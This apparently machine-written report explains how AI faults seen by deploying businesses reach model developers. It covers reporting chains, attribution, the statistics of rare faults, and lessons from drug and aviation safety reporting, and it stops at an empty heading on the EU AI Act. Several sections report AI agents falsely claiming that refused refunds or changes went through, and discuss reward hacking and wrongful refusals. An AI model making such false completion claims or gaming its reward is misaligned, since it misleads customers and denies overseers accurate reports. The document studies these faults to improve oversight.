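# How misbehaviour seen by businesses that use AI models gets back to the models' developers

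## How a fault seen by a business can reach the developer of the model

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other organisations build products on. Developing a leading one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a few companies do it and thousands of other businesses pay to use their models. These businesses use the models in settings that the developers never tested, such as a clinic's ticket queue or a retailer's returns desk. They sometimes see a model refuse a proper request, state something false or pursue the wrong goal. The developer would want to know, since the same fault may be affecting its other customers. But a report of the fault has to pass through several firms to reach the developer, and there may be no one responsible for passing it on.

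### Who is involved

The company that trains the model is its developer; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. A business that puts the model to work in its own product or operations is a deployer. (EU law uses the word more narrowly. The AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, separates the "provider" of an AI system from its "deployer".)

A cloud company often stands between the business and the developer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) reports that nearly all AI products depend on firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google for computing, storage and networks. These firms also offer other companies' models. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on office work, using OpenAI's models through OpenAI itself but every Anthropic model through Amazon's service, Bedrock. A business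 that rents a model through a cloud company may have that company, rather than the developer, as its first point of contact.

Further down the chain there can be more than one deployer, and no party controls the whole chain. For example, a software firm might build a support tool on the model and sell it to a retailer, whose shoppers chat with it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds a last party, the recipient, who is affected by the AI's action but had no part in producing it.

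How easily a fault can be reported and investigated depends on who saw it. A business customer has logs and a contract, while an individual user has only a chat window. The developer's own staff can rerun the model as often as they like. An outside victim may not know that a model was involved.

### How a model learns, and what surrounds it

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections (its weights) when the model makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward signal, and training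 makes high-scoring answers more frequent. The score may be based on people's preferences or, in maths and programming, on an automatic check of the result.

A model learns to do whatever its training score rewards. If a developer trains a model on simulated support chats and the scoring program reads only the conversation, the sentence "I've issued your refund" gets the same score whether or not any money moved. The model can then learn to write it without issuing a refund. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a shortcut that defeats its purpose. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, outlines a refund test that avoids this problem by checking that the refund's recorded status is "processed", as well as grading the tone of the chat.

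Careful scoring does not catch every fault. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to the company's public description of how its models should behave, acknowledges that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use. It also acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

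Customers always use a model through a harness, the software that holds the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools it can call, its memory and its permissions. Some developers offer ready-made harnesses, and deployers can also write their own. Separate programs called filters may block certain inputs or outputs, and the servers that everything runs on can have faults of their own. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model working together. A complaint about an agent is also about the two together.

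### A refund that never went out

In an invented example, an online clothes shop runs a support agent on a model that it rents through a cloud company. A customer has returned a coat and wants her €80 back. The agent calls the shop's refund tool and the payment system rejects the request, but the agent writes, "I've issued your refund. It should arrive within five days." The customer thanks the agent and closes the chat.

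Current models can falsely report that a change went through, even after software has plainly refused it. Sadon and colleagues gave 19 models 41 tasks in simulated companies, three times each. In most tasks, a software layer refused every change the model attempted and stated that nothing had changed. The most common violation was a false claim, typically that a refused change had gone through, appearing in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. Every model made at least one such claim. The tasks deliberately included traps, and Eon, the company behind the study, sells the simulator, so this rate should not be taken as an estimate of how often this happens in real businesses.

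Five things have to happen before the shop's experience can change anything at the developer. Someone has to notice the fault, and someone has to report it. The developer then has to triage the report, which means sorting it by credibility, severity and likely cause to decide whether to investigate. Someone has to attribute the fault to the model, the harness, the servers or the way people used the product, and someone has to make a change in response.

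**Noticing** the fault is hard because the shop at first sees only a short, polite chat that ends with a satisfied customer. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a task from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the shop's case, the outcome is a missing line in a ledger, which is easy to overlook. Sadon and colleagues write that "the most common failure leaves no wrong record." The first sign is probably an annoyed email a week later. A member of staff apologises and sends the €80 by hand without ever opening the chat log, so the observation goes no further.

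Some deployers look much harder for faults. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, inspects its support agent's conversations around the clock. An AI model ranks the conversations by how suspicious they look, some then get a deeper analysis, and an independent reviewing step challenges that analysis. Low satisfaction or a long chat does not count as proof of a fault. In one refund chat that looked like a failure, the customer was frustrated, the agent never gave a refund status, and the order on the screen came from the wrong merchant. The inspection, which took 26 minutes and included a second review, found that the agent had followed the only path its rules allowed. A small business such as a clothes shop is unlikely to run a system like this.

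The next step is **reporting**, where the shop's interests differ from the developer's. Suppose an engineer at the shop does open the log, and finds eleven more chats like it among the month's 600 refund requests. The easy fix is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model never to confirm a refund without a confirmation number from the tool. If that works, the shop has solved its problem and has little reason to tell anyone. A guide to good practice, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), recommends that downstream firms report critical faults and incidents to the model's provider. The engineer still has to work out whether that means the cloud company, the developer or the vendor of the support tool.

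At worst, triage starts with a screenshot and a complaint such as "your model lied to our customer". In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel want a report to name the system, give timestamps, explain how to reproduce the flaw and state how often the bad output appears. Developers also need the model's version and the channel through which the customer reached it, according to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *FLARE-AI*, though most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

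To rerun the refund chat, the developer would need the full system prompt, the tool definitions, every earlier message and the exact text the refund tool returned. Jiang and colleagues preserve four records for each failure they study: the requests sent to the model, the agent's outputs and tool calls, the saved state of the system, and what the user's screen showed. The shop could assemble all four, but the developer handles at most the first two. It keeps neither under zero data retention, a contract term by which it does not store a customer's inputs and outputs.

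Chance can also make a fault hard to reproduce, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. Twelve bad chats in 600 is 2%. If replays show the fault at that rate, ten in a row will come out clean about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). Someone could reasonably close the report as "could not reproduce" after ten tries, but the developer would need roughly 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once.

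### Why one transcript seldom settles the cause

Different faults can show a customer the same false message about a refund. The refund tool may have returned "success" although the payment system had declined, which is a bug in the shop's software that the model passed on. The model may have misread an error code, which is a lack of skill. The customer may have pasted in a fake note from a manager approving the refund, which is misuse by a person. Or the model may have had a clear refusal in its input and written the opposite, perhaps because replies like that scored well in training. Only this last case should be called misalignment, meaning behaviour that pursues something other than what the developer, the deployer or the user intended.

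Someone who reads only the dialogue can easily mistake the cause of a fault. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated customers, records a chat in which an agent running on the model Muse Glimmer 30B said in seven consecutive replies that it was looking up or validating a customer's details, but never did. The test's software runs a tool only when the model writes a bracketed marker on a line of its own, and the model had left the marker out. It called no tool in 660 of its 1,452 customer-service conversations, while another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, called at least one in every conversation. The marker rule and the count point to a formatting failure, which nobody could have identified from the dialogue because the replies alone look like stalling or deceit.

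Even a log that includes tool results can leave it unclear whether the model or the software around it caused a fault. In a real Keeta chat from August 2026, a customer asked about an order from one merchant and the agent reported on an old order from another. The customer corrected it, but the next order card still showed the old order. Jiang and colleagues record that the review confirmed the defect with high confidence. However, the order lookup tool had also kept returning the old order, so the card reflected the state of the software as well as the model's choice.

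Whether a message counts as a false claim can also depend on small differences in timing. When a model sent a change and a message announcing it in the same turn, and the change was then refused, Sadon and colleagues did not count the message as a false claim, because the model could not yet know that the change would fail.

Whether a behaviour counts as a fault can depend on whose intention it is judged against. In one of Sadon and colleagues' refund tasks, the deployer's instructions forbid the agent to tell a customer that a refund was denied. The agent must instead write that the request is with the finance department, though nobody has sent it there. A model that complies does what the deployer wanted but misleads the user. Sadon and colleagues count this as a violation, but a deployer who wrote such an instruction is unlikely to report it. OpenAI argues for publishing its Model Spec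 partly because a public statement of intended behaviour helps people tell whether something is "a bug or a feature". The Model Spec also sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

Researchers' labels deserve some suspicion for similar reasons. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) classifies a refund chat by GPT-5.5 as deception. The agent had openly stated that the system blocked the refund. The chat was labelled deceptive because the agent also wrote that the money "should" follow once someone corrected the order's eligibility, after the tool had twice returned that the order was not eligible. That statement could be deception or a hopeful guess.

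The better method is to replay the failure and change one thing at a time. Jiang and colleagues do this where they can, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends it. For the refund, that means running the same chat with another model, then with a cleaner prompt, then with a tool that returns a clear refusal. If the false claim still appears with the cleaner prompt and the clear refusal but not with the other model, that points to the original model as the cause. A thorough investigation needs both the shop, which owns the refund tool, and the developer, which owns the training records.

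Automated tools cannot yet reliably find the source of a failure, even when they support their explanations with evidence. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tested how well failures can be traced in agents that handle images as well as text. The best set-up scored 75.71 for grounding its explanations in evidence, but only 39.26 for locating the original error and 35.56 for classifying it.

### Where a change can be made

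Once someone has settled on a cause, there are six places to act, listed here roughly from the quickest to the slowest.

| Place | Who can act | What it might mean for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's prompt | The shop | An instruction never to confirm a refund without a confirmation number |
| The developer's harness | The developer | A clearer signal to the model when a tool call fails; it helps only customers who use that harness |
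| The servers | The developer or the cloud company | Repair of a fault that garbles or drops tool results |
| An added filter | The developer, the cloud company or the shop | A program that holds back any reply announcing a refund that the ledger does not show |
| The reward signal or training data | The developer | Practice chats in which the refund tool refuses, scored against the database |
| The next model | The developer | A broader change in training, which reaches the shop only when it switches models |

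The quick remedies leave the model's habit in place. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could handle at once, and added resets to the harness to compensate. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this case and warns that such fixes build in assumptions about a model's weaknesses that become outdated as models improve. A prompt fix also protects only the business that applies it. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some risks are better handled in the model than by asking every firm downstream to build overlapping safeguards, and a false report of a completed action seems to be one of those risks.

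Retraining can introduce new problems, so attribution has to come first. If the shop's tool was at fault and the developer trains on the case anyway, the model learns to work around a broken tool. Retraining can also go wrong when the diagnosis is correct. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on 280 repaired failures with a common method that teaches it to prefer the better of two replies. The model began handing customers over to a human in the first turn and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Training on the same repairs with a different method kept its pass rate at 94.1%.

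Keeta could try both because it had become a developer as well as a customer. Its support agent had run on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the company set out to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own, partly because a deployer has little control over how a rented model behaves or when it is updated. Over five rounds of training, the share of the new model's simulated conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Keeta had the logs, the tools and the weights, and the repairs went into its own model.

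## Theory: why rare faults go unseen and unreported

The faults that Keeta set out to remove were fairly common. Even after the last round of training, about one in 50 simulated conversations contained such a fault. Many faults are far rarer. A rare fault can affect at least one of a model's customers every day while hardly any customer sees it twice, and a business that has seen a fault only once has little to report and little reason to report it.

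### The arithmetic of a rare fault

Suppose a model falsely claims to have completed an action once in every 100,000 runs, where a run is one complete task, such as a support chat. If 1,000 deployers each make 10,000 runs a month, they make 10 million runs in total, and the fault occurs about 100 times a month. These rates, and those that follow, are illustrative.

Each deployer, however, sees the fault only once every ten months on average. The chance that a given deployer has at least one case in a month is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 9.5%, and the chance of two or more is under 0.5%. In a typical month, about 90 firms have exactly one case, which is too few to show a pattern, and about five have more than one. By the time a second case arrives, many of the 90 will have changed their prompt or moved to a newer model.

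Suppose deployers notice 30% of the cases, report 5% of those they notice, and give enough detail for the developer to reproduce half of those they report. Of the 100 cases, 30 are noticed, 1.5 are reported and 0.75 are reproducible. The developer averages less than one usable report a month and gets none in nearly half of all months.

The answer depends heavily on the rates, as changing them one at a time makes clear.

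| Assumption changed | Usable reports |
|---|---|
| None (the starting case) | 0.75 a month |
| The fault is ten times as common | 7.5 a month |
| Deployers notice 90% of cases | 2.25 a month |
| Deployers notice 3% of cases | One every 13 months |
| Deployers report 20% of what they notice | 3 a month |
| The developer can reproduce only 10% of reports | One every 7 months |

Since the rates multiply, improving the stage with the lowest rate can add the most usable reports. The developer would have 1.5 usable reports a month if it could reproduce every report, 2.5 if deployers noticed every case, or 15 if deployers reported every case they noticed. For a fault that deployers notice only 3% of the time, noticing limits the number of usable reports more than reporting does.

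The calculation spreads the fault evenly over all the deployers, which is unrealistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely individual queries were to produce a given bad output, and found that the risk is often concentrated in a small number of queries. If so, the 100 cases might all fall on ten deployers whose tools or wording trigger the fault. Each would see it ten times a month, enough to recognise a pattern and replay it. But the developer would then hear from ten customers with unusual set-ups while the other 990 had no complaints, and could easily conclude that the ten had built bad harnesses.

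### Why testing before release misses the same faults

Developers' own tests can miss rare faults for the same statistical reason. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of showing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take roughly 300,000 runs. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, while models in use process billions a day.

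Jones and colleagues propose forecasting rare failures from common near-failures. Even a query that nearly always produces a safe answer has a small probability of producing a bad one. They estimate that probability for each query in a small test set, take the ten riskiest, and fit a line to how the worst query's risk grows with the number of queries. They then extend the line to the scale of real use. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

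This method helps only with faults that the developer has already thought of, because it needs a definition of the bad behaviour. It also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones customers will send. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour, and these also start from a behaviour that someone has specified. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. A developer that has never seen a clothes shop's refund tool may not know to look for false refunds. A report from the shop would supply the definition, and these methods could then estimate how common the fault is.

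### When reporting is worth the trouble

A deployer that has noticed a fault gains from reporting it if

q × V > C + R

where q is the chance that the report leads to a fix, V is what the fix would be worth to that deployer, C is the cost of writing up the case, and R is the expected cost of exposing customers' data or embarrassing the firm. A legal duty to report, where one exists, adds a penalty for keeping quiet.

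Suppose the shop with twelve false refund messages a month loses €50 in staff time and goodwill on each, or €7,200 a year. If a report has a 10% chance of producing a fix, it is worth €720 to the shop. Four hours of an engineer's time might cost €300 and the risk of exposure might add €100, so the shop should report. But if the engineer first adds a line to the system prompt that prevents nine in ten of the messages, the shop's loss falls to €720 a year, although the fault in the model is unchanged. A report is then worth only €72, so the shop should keep quiet.

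The fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs costs a deployer with 1.2 cases a year €60. A report with a 10% chance of getting it fixed is worth €6 to that deployer, but would cost €400 to write. The fix would save all 1,000 deployers a total of €60,000 a year, so the report would be worth €6,000 to the group. Economists call this a public-good problem, because no single deployer gains enough to justify writing a report that would benefit them all.

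Some of those who benefit from a report are the reporter's competitors. When the developer fixes a fault, every business that uses the model gets the fix, including those that never noticed the fault or found a way around it. A business with a good workaround may even prefer that the fault remain, because it hurts less careful rivals more.

The benefit of a report also tends to be limited to one developer. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with one another, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. Someone who wants every affected developer to know has to file a separate report with each, and the forms that Longpre and colleagues compared ranged from 7 to 53 fields. This raises C for the reports that would be useful to the most developers.

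### Leaving instead of complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a dissatisfied customer can complain to the supplier, which he called voice, or take the business elsewhere, which he called exit. Exit is often easier, and Hirschman worried that the customers who care most about quality would leave first, depriving the supplier of the most useful complaints.

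A deployer that rents its model through a cloud company can often switch to another in the same catalogue. It will have to retest its prompts and tools, but so would moving to the next version of the old model. Keeta went further and trained a replacement for GPT-5.4. When a customer leaves, the developer learns that usage has fallen, which could be due to price, speed, a competitor's sales call or a false refund message.

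A workaround gives the developer even less information than exit, because the customer keeps paying. It is probably also the most common response, since adding a line to a prompt takes minutes.

Individual users face a similar choice. A shopper who is misled about a refund by a shop's AI model can complain to the shop or buy elsewhere. She has no contract with the developer and may never learn which company trained the model, so her complaint reaches the developer only if the shop passes it on.

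### Why a developer might listen, and why it might not

In the starting case, there is one usable report for about every 130 occurrences of the fault. A developer that understood this would treat a single well-documented report as evidence of a problem affecting many paying customers. The report would also give the developer free information that it could not easily produce itself.

The person doing triage sees a single report in a queue of complaints that mostly have other causes. Suppose that one in 100 messages saying "your model lied" describes a real fault in the model and that a proper investigation takes ten hours. Finding each real fault would take an average of 1,000 hours of skilled work. Closing a report as "could not reproduce" takes almost no time, and if that was a mistake, nobody is likely to find out.

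A confirmed fault also creates problems for the developer, which may have to retrain the model, tell other customers or defend itself in a dispute. The drug industry has faced this conflict of interest for longer. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the adverse reactions they reported to regulators. Disguising reactions is much worse than closing a support ticket too early, but the incentive is similar, because the firm best placed to confirm a fault is also the one that confirming it would harm.

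### Faults that look like good service

Some faults are easier to notice than others. If an agent refuses to process a valid refund, the customer asks for a human and the shop finds out within minutes. If the agent says it has issued a refund when it hasn't, the customer is satisfied at first, and by the time anyone complains the shop may have deleted the log.

Suppose a model shows each fault 100 times a month across all deployers, and deployers notice 90% of the wrongful refusals but 3% of the false announcements. With the other rates unchanged, the developer receives 30 usable reports of wrongful refusals for every report of a false announcement. A developer who judged the model by these reports alone would conclude that it was far too cautious and almost always honest.

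The bias also makes it hard to judge whether a repair has worked. Complaints will fall if the developer trains the model to check the refund's status before announcing it, but they will also fall if the training only makes false announcements more convincing, for example by adding a plausible reference number.

### Medicine: most known reactions go unreported

The rates in the starting case are guesses, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI models. Medicine has better data, because researchers can monitor a group of patients closely, count the adverse drug reactions and check how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

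These figures cover both noticing and reporting, since close monitoring also finds reactions that the patient's own doctor missed. The comparable figure in the starting case is 1.5% of all occurrences (30% times 5%), which is rather pessimistic next to the median of 6% in medicine. At that median, and with half the reports reproducible, the developer would receive three usable reports a month. Rates from the middle half of the studies would give between one and nine.

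The evidence is mixed on whether people report serious harm much more reliably. In studies of general practice that counted serious drug reactions separately, the median unreported share was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In the hospital studies it stayed at 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. Local practice seems to matter a great deal, since 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at a single Australian centre had a report on file.

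The reasons health professionals give for not reporting adverse drug reactions fit the inequality quite well. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies and counted how many mentioned each reason. Lack of time or motivation, which is C, appeared in 84.6% of them. Fear of a lawsuit, which is part of R, appeared in 29.2%. The belief that one case could add nothing to medical knowledge, which amounts to a low q, appeared in 27.7%. A third of the studies mentioned the attribution problem, as the belief that one can hardly ever be certain which drug caused a reaction. The most frequent reason, in 86.2% of the studies, was not knowing what to report, or how and where to report it.

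Nearly half of the studies also mentioned complacency, the belief that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market. A deployer might similarly assume that a famous model must have passed its tests, so the mistake must be in the deployer's own software. A lesser reason for not reporting was that the patient had stopped taking the medicine, which is an example of Hirschman's exit.

Little had changed since the same group's earlier review in 2009. Training sessions raised reporting, but the effect faded. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites evidence that payment, education or both can improve reporting by hospital clinicians. It also warns that under-reporting may delay the withdrawal of a dangerous drug.

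Two differences should make reporting work less well for AI than for medicine. A doctor has a professional duty to patients and usually reports to a public body, while a deployer is a commercial customer reporting to its supplier. A drug also stays the same for years, whereas a developer may replace a model before a second report arrives. But a developer with the full record of a chat can rerun it a thousand times to see how often the fault occurs, and nobody can test a drug reaction that way on a patient. One good report about a model can therefore be more useful than one good report about a drug.

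### Aviation: making it safe to report

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. The plane hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details to pilots at other airlines. A deployer that fixes its own prompt is in much the same position.

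The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for it, but NASA runs it, so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the body that can punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts look at each report within five working days. They can phone the reporter for details, and they group reports about the same event and remove anything that would identify the people involved. If a report reveals a hazard, they alert whoever can remove it, but they cannot order a change.

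Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days will not be fined or have their certificate suspended. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and people with a violation in the previous five years. It changes R in the inequality from a burden to a benefit, so a pilot has a reason to report even if q is zero.

Intake has grown from about 400 reports a month in the early days to 8,846 in February 2026, when the system issued 36 alerts, or one for roughly every 250 reports. General Aviation News (2025) gives an official estimate of about 30 minutes of work per report, or 50,000 hours a year. These numbers show that people will report in large volumes when it is safe and useful to do so. The share of incidents that people report is unknown, because nobody knows how many incidents occur.

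Recording many incidents has not been enough to prevent accidents, either. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to the *Washington Examiner* article *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* (2026), tracking systems had recorded more than 15,200 incidents of reduced separation between helicopters and airliners near the airport since 2021, 85 of them close calls. An investigator told the hearing that the FAA had mostly reviewed such events one at a time, asking whether anyone had broken a rule, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, included the failure to review available data regularly in its finding of probable cause. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026)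 also lists a lack of proactive data sharing among the safety issues. A developer that reviews and closes each odd transcript separately would make the same mistake, with much less data.

The aviation system would be hard to copy for AI. The FAA can waive penalties because it licenses pilots, while a deployer mainly fears its customers, its competitors and privacy law, and no single body can protect it from all of these. Pilots are also on board the aircraft, so they have a stronger interest in safety than a shop has in its chat logs. The greatest difficulty is anonymity. A near-miss report is still useful without the pilot's name, but the records a developer needs to reproduce a fault often identify the business and contain its customers' data, so anonymising them may remove the evidence.

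### Software: pressure from publicity

Software companies also have reasons to delay a repair, and security researchers have long argued that publishing a vulnerability forces them to act. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this with records from CERT, which coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, and from the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure makes vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and more slowly to those that CERT had not disclosed.

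The effect may be less certain than that figure suggests. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had released. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed vulnerabilities than privately reported ones. The post suggests that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors hurry to fix those. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private reports took about 35% longer to produce a patch. But in this type of model a positive coefficient means faster patching, and the post's net coefficient for private reports is positive. Either the post describes the variable the wrong way round or its conclusion should be reversed. The post also calls the model's quality very poor. The original study is still the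 better evidence because its results were consistent across two data sets, but both analyses show that a simple comparison of public and private reports would be misleading.

Publicity puts pressure on software developers partly because a vulnerability is usually a definite defect in a known version, which outsiders can demonstrate and attackers may exploit the day after it is published. An AI developer can more easily dismiss a published transcript of a false refund message as one bad answer in 100,000, and there may be no attacker to worry about. Even if the developer accepts the claim, it may have no patch to issue and may only be able to add a filter now or change the next round of training. Publicity also does more harm to a business that deploys AI than to a security researcher, who gains a reputation from finding other people's mistakes. The clothes shop would have to announce that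 its own support agent had been misleading its customers.

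## Contracts and laws: what developers may see and who must report

Even if the clothes shop doesn't report the false refund messages, the developer might learn about them by reading the chats, or because a law required someone to report them. Contracts with business customers mostly prevent developers from reading the chats. The EU, California and New York have reporting laws, but these deal with serious harm and give a business almost no reason to contact the developer.

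### What developers may do with business traffic

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train on the traffic of paying business customers by default. OpenAI may do so only if the customer opts in, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's terms of June 2025, as summarised in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, rule out training on customer content. In its terms for the Gemini models, Google promises not to use paying customers' prompts and answers to improve its products. It may use those of developers on its free tier, and human reviewers may read them.

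Individual users get less protection than businesses. According to Terms.Law, which compares the companies' terms, Anthropic's terms allow it to train on consumers' chats unless the user switches this off. Anthropic may therefore learn more when a shopper asks Claude about a refund directly than when the same shopper asks a shop's agent that runs on Claude.

A developer that promises not to train on a customer's data may still store it for a while. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic normally deleted inputs and outputs from business software after about 30 days, and Google kept Gemini logs for 55 days. They kept traffic longer if a safety filter had flagged it or the law required it. When a customer leaves, OpenAI deletes their content within 30 days, with two exceptions, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Courts can override such promises, as a US court did in a 2025 copyright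 case when it made OpenAI spend several months preserving output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

A complaint can take more than thirty days to reach the developer. The customer who returned the coat complains a week after the chat. The shop's engineer might look at the log three weeks later and take another week to write to the developer. By then 35 days have passed and the developer has deleted its copy.

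Even within the 30 days, few people at the developer are allowed to read the shop's chats. OpenAI's published policy limits access to authorised staff who need it for technical support, suspected abuse or legal compliance, and to contractors who review suspected abuse. Abuse here means misuse by the customer, such as writing malware. A filter that searches for malware is unlikely to flag a polite chat about a coat. European data protection law adds another limit. The shop is normally the "controller" of its customers' personal data, and the developer is a "processor" that may handle the data only on the shop's instructions. OpenAI sets out these obligations in a data processing addendum, which forms part of its agreement with business customers (OpenAI, 2025). Staff who browsed the shop's chats for interesting failures might well exceed those instructions.

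These limits protect the shop and its customers, and many businesses would not use the models without them. But they can also make problems harder to investigate. Anthropic has acknowledged that its own privacy controls slowed one investigation into faulty answers.

### What zero data retention removes

Even under zero data retention, filters can check the text as it passes through, and the developer usually keeps some technical data, such as the time, the model version and the amount of text. The developer can therefore see how much the shop's agent used the model in March, but not what the agent told anyone.

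The developer then has no logs to search when a complaint arrives, and it can't look for earlier cases once it knows what the fault looks like. The second loss is probably more serious, because a business can attach one bad chat to a complaint, but only the developer could have searched thousands of customers' logs for the same pattern.

Developers generally grant zero data retention on request to customers that qualify, but some features that depend on stored data don't work with it. Hospitals, banks and law firms have the strongest reasons to ask for it. In these businesses, a false report that an action was completed could also do far more damage than an unpaid €80.

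### What changes when a customer sends feedback

Feedback is the main exception to these limits. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms let customers decide at their "sole discretion" whether to give feedback, and let Anthropic use, at its own risk, any feedback it received. A business that clicks a feedback button or writes to support can therefore give the developer material that the developer could not otherwise use.

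It is less clear how the developer may use a chat log that the business attaches. The complaint is feedback, but the log is also customer content, which the developer has promised not to train on. It would help if the engineer at the shop stated in writing whether the developer may use the log only for investigation or also for training. She also needs a lawful basis for sharing her customers' names and order details, or has to remove them first.

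Even when a user has agreed to training, the developer may lack some of the evidence. According to *Is my data used for model training*, Anthropic's help page for consumer accounts, the data Anthropic may use includes the whole related conversation but not raw content from connected tools, unless someone has copied it into the chat. There are good privacy reasons for this, since a connected tool might be the user's entire Google Drive, but an investigator needs to know what the tool returned.

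### What the contract requires of the customer

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agentic features do on their behalf and for supervising those features as closely as the consequences warrant. A customer who finds an error in a purchase must promptly raise it with the bank or payment provider, but the terms don't require them to tell OpenAI that its model made the error.

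Under a 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement, customers must promptly notify the company of any unauthorised access to their accounts, such as through a stolen password, but they don't have to report an agent that invents refunds. This is unsurprising in a contract that mainly protects the supplier. A duty to report every odd answer would also be impossible to enforce, and might bring the developer too many complaints about bad prompts.

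People who share a customised version of ChatGPT, known as a GPT, grant OpenAI a licence to use, store and test it, including its instructions. OpenAI can therefore rerun a faulty GPT with the builder's own prompt. The section of the terms on ordinary access to OpenAI's models through software contains no such licence.

### Models reached through a cloud company or run from downloaded weights

A developer may see even less when a business rents its model from a cloud company. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, the models run in accounts that Amazon controls, and the models' developers have no access to customers' prompts or answers. Microsoft makes a similar promise about the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. Bedrock also doesn't log prompts and answers unless the customer turns logging on. If a shop never did so and its own software keeps no log, there may be no record of the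 chat.

Some cloud catalogues instead pass requests on to the developer's own servers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* have a separate part for services it sells through other companies' marketplaces. A business that wants to know who can see its traffic has to check the terms for the specific model on the cloud it uses.

These arrangements can hide many cases of a rare fault from the developer. If 40% of runs fall under zero data retention and another 30% go through clouds that show the developer nothing, then for the fault that occurs 100 times a month across 1,000 deployers, even a perfect search of the developer's own logs would find only about 30 of the 100 cases. These percentages are invented because developers do not publish the real ones. The missing 70 are also unlikely to be a random sample, since more of them probably come from large and heavily regulated businesses.

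When a business downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer sees nothing, not even how often the model is used. The business is well placed to investigate misbehaviour because it has the full logs and the exact weights, and no supplier can replace the model before it has finished. Reporting the result is harder, because businesses often train downloaded models further or compress them to save memory, and either change could have caused the fault. A developer would reasonably ask whether the original weights behave the same way. Even if the developer confirms the fault and releases a corrected model, it cannot install the correction on anyone else's machines.

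### Who must report to whom under the EU AI Act

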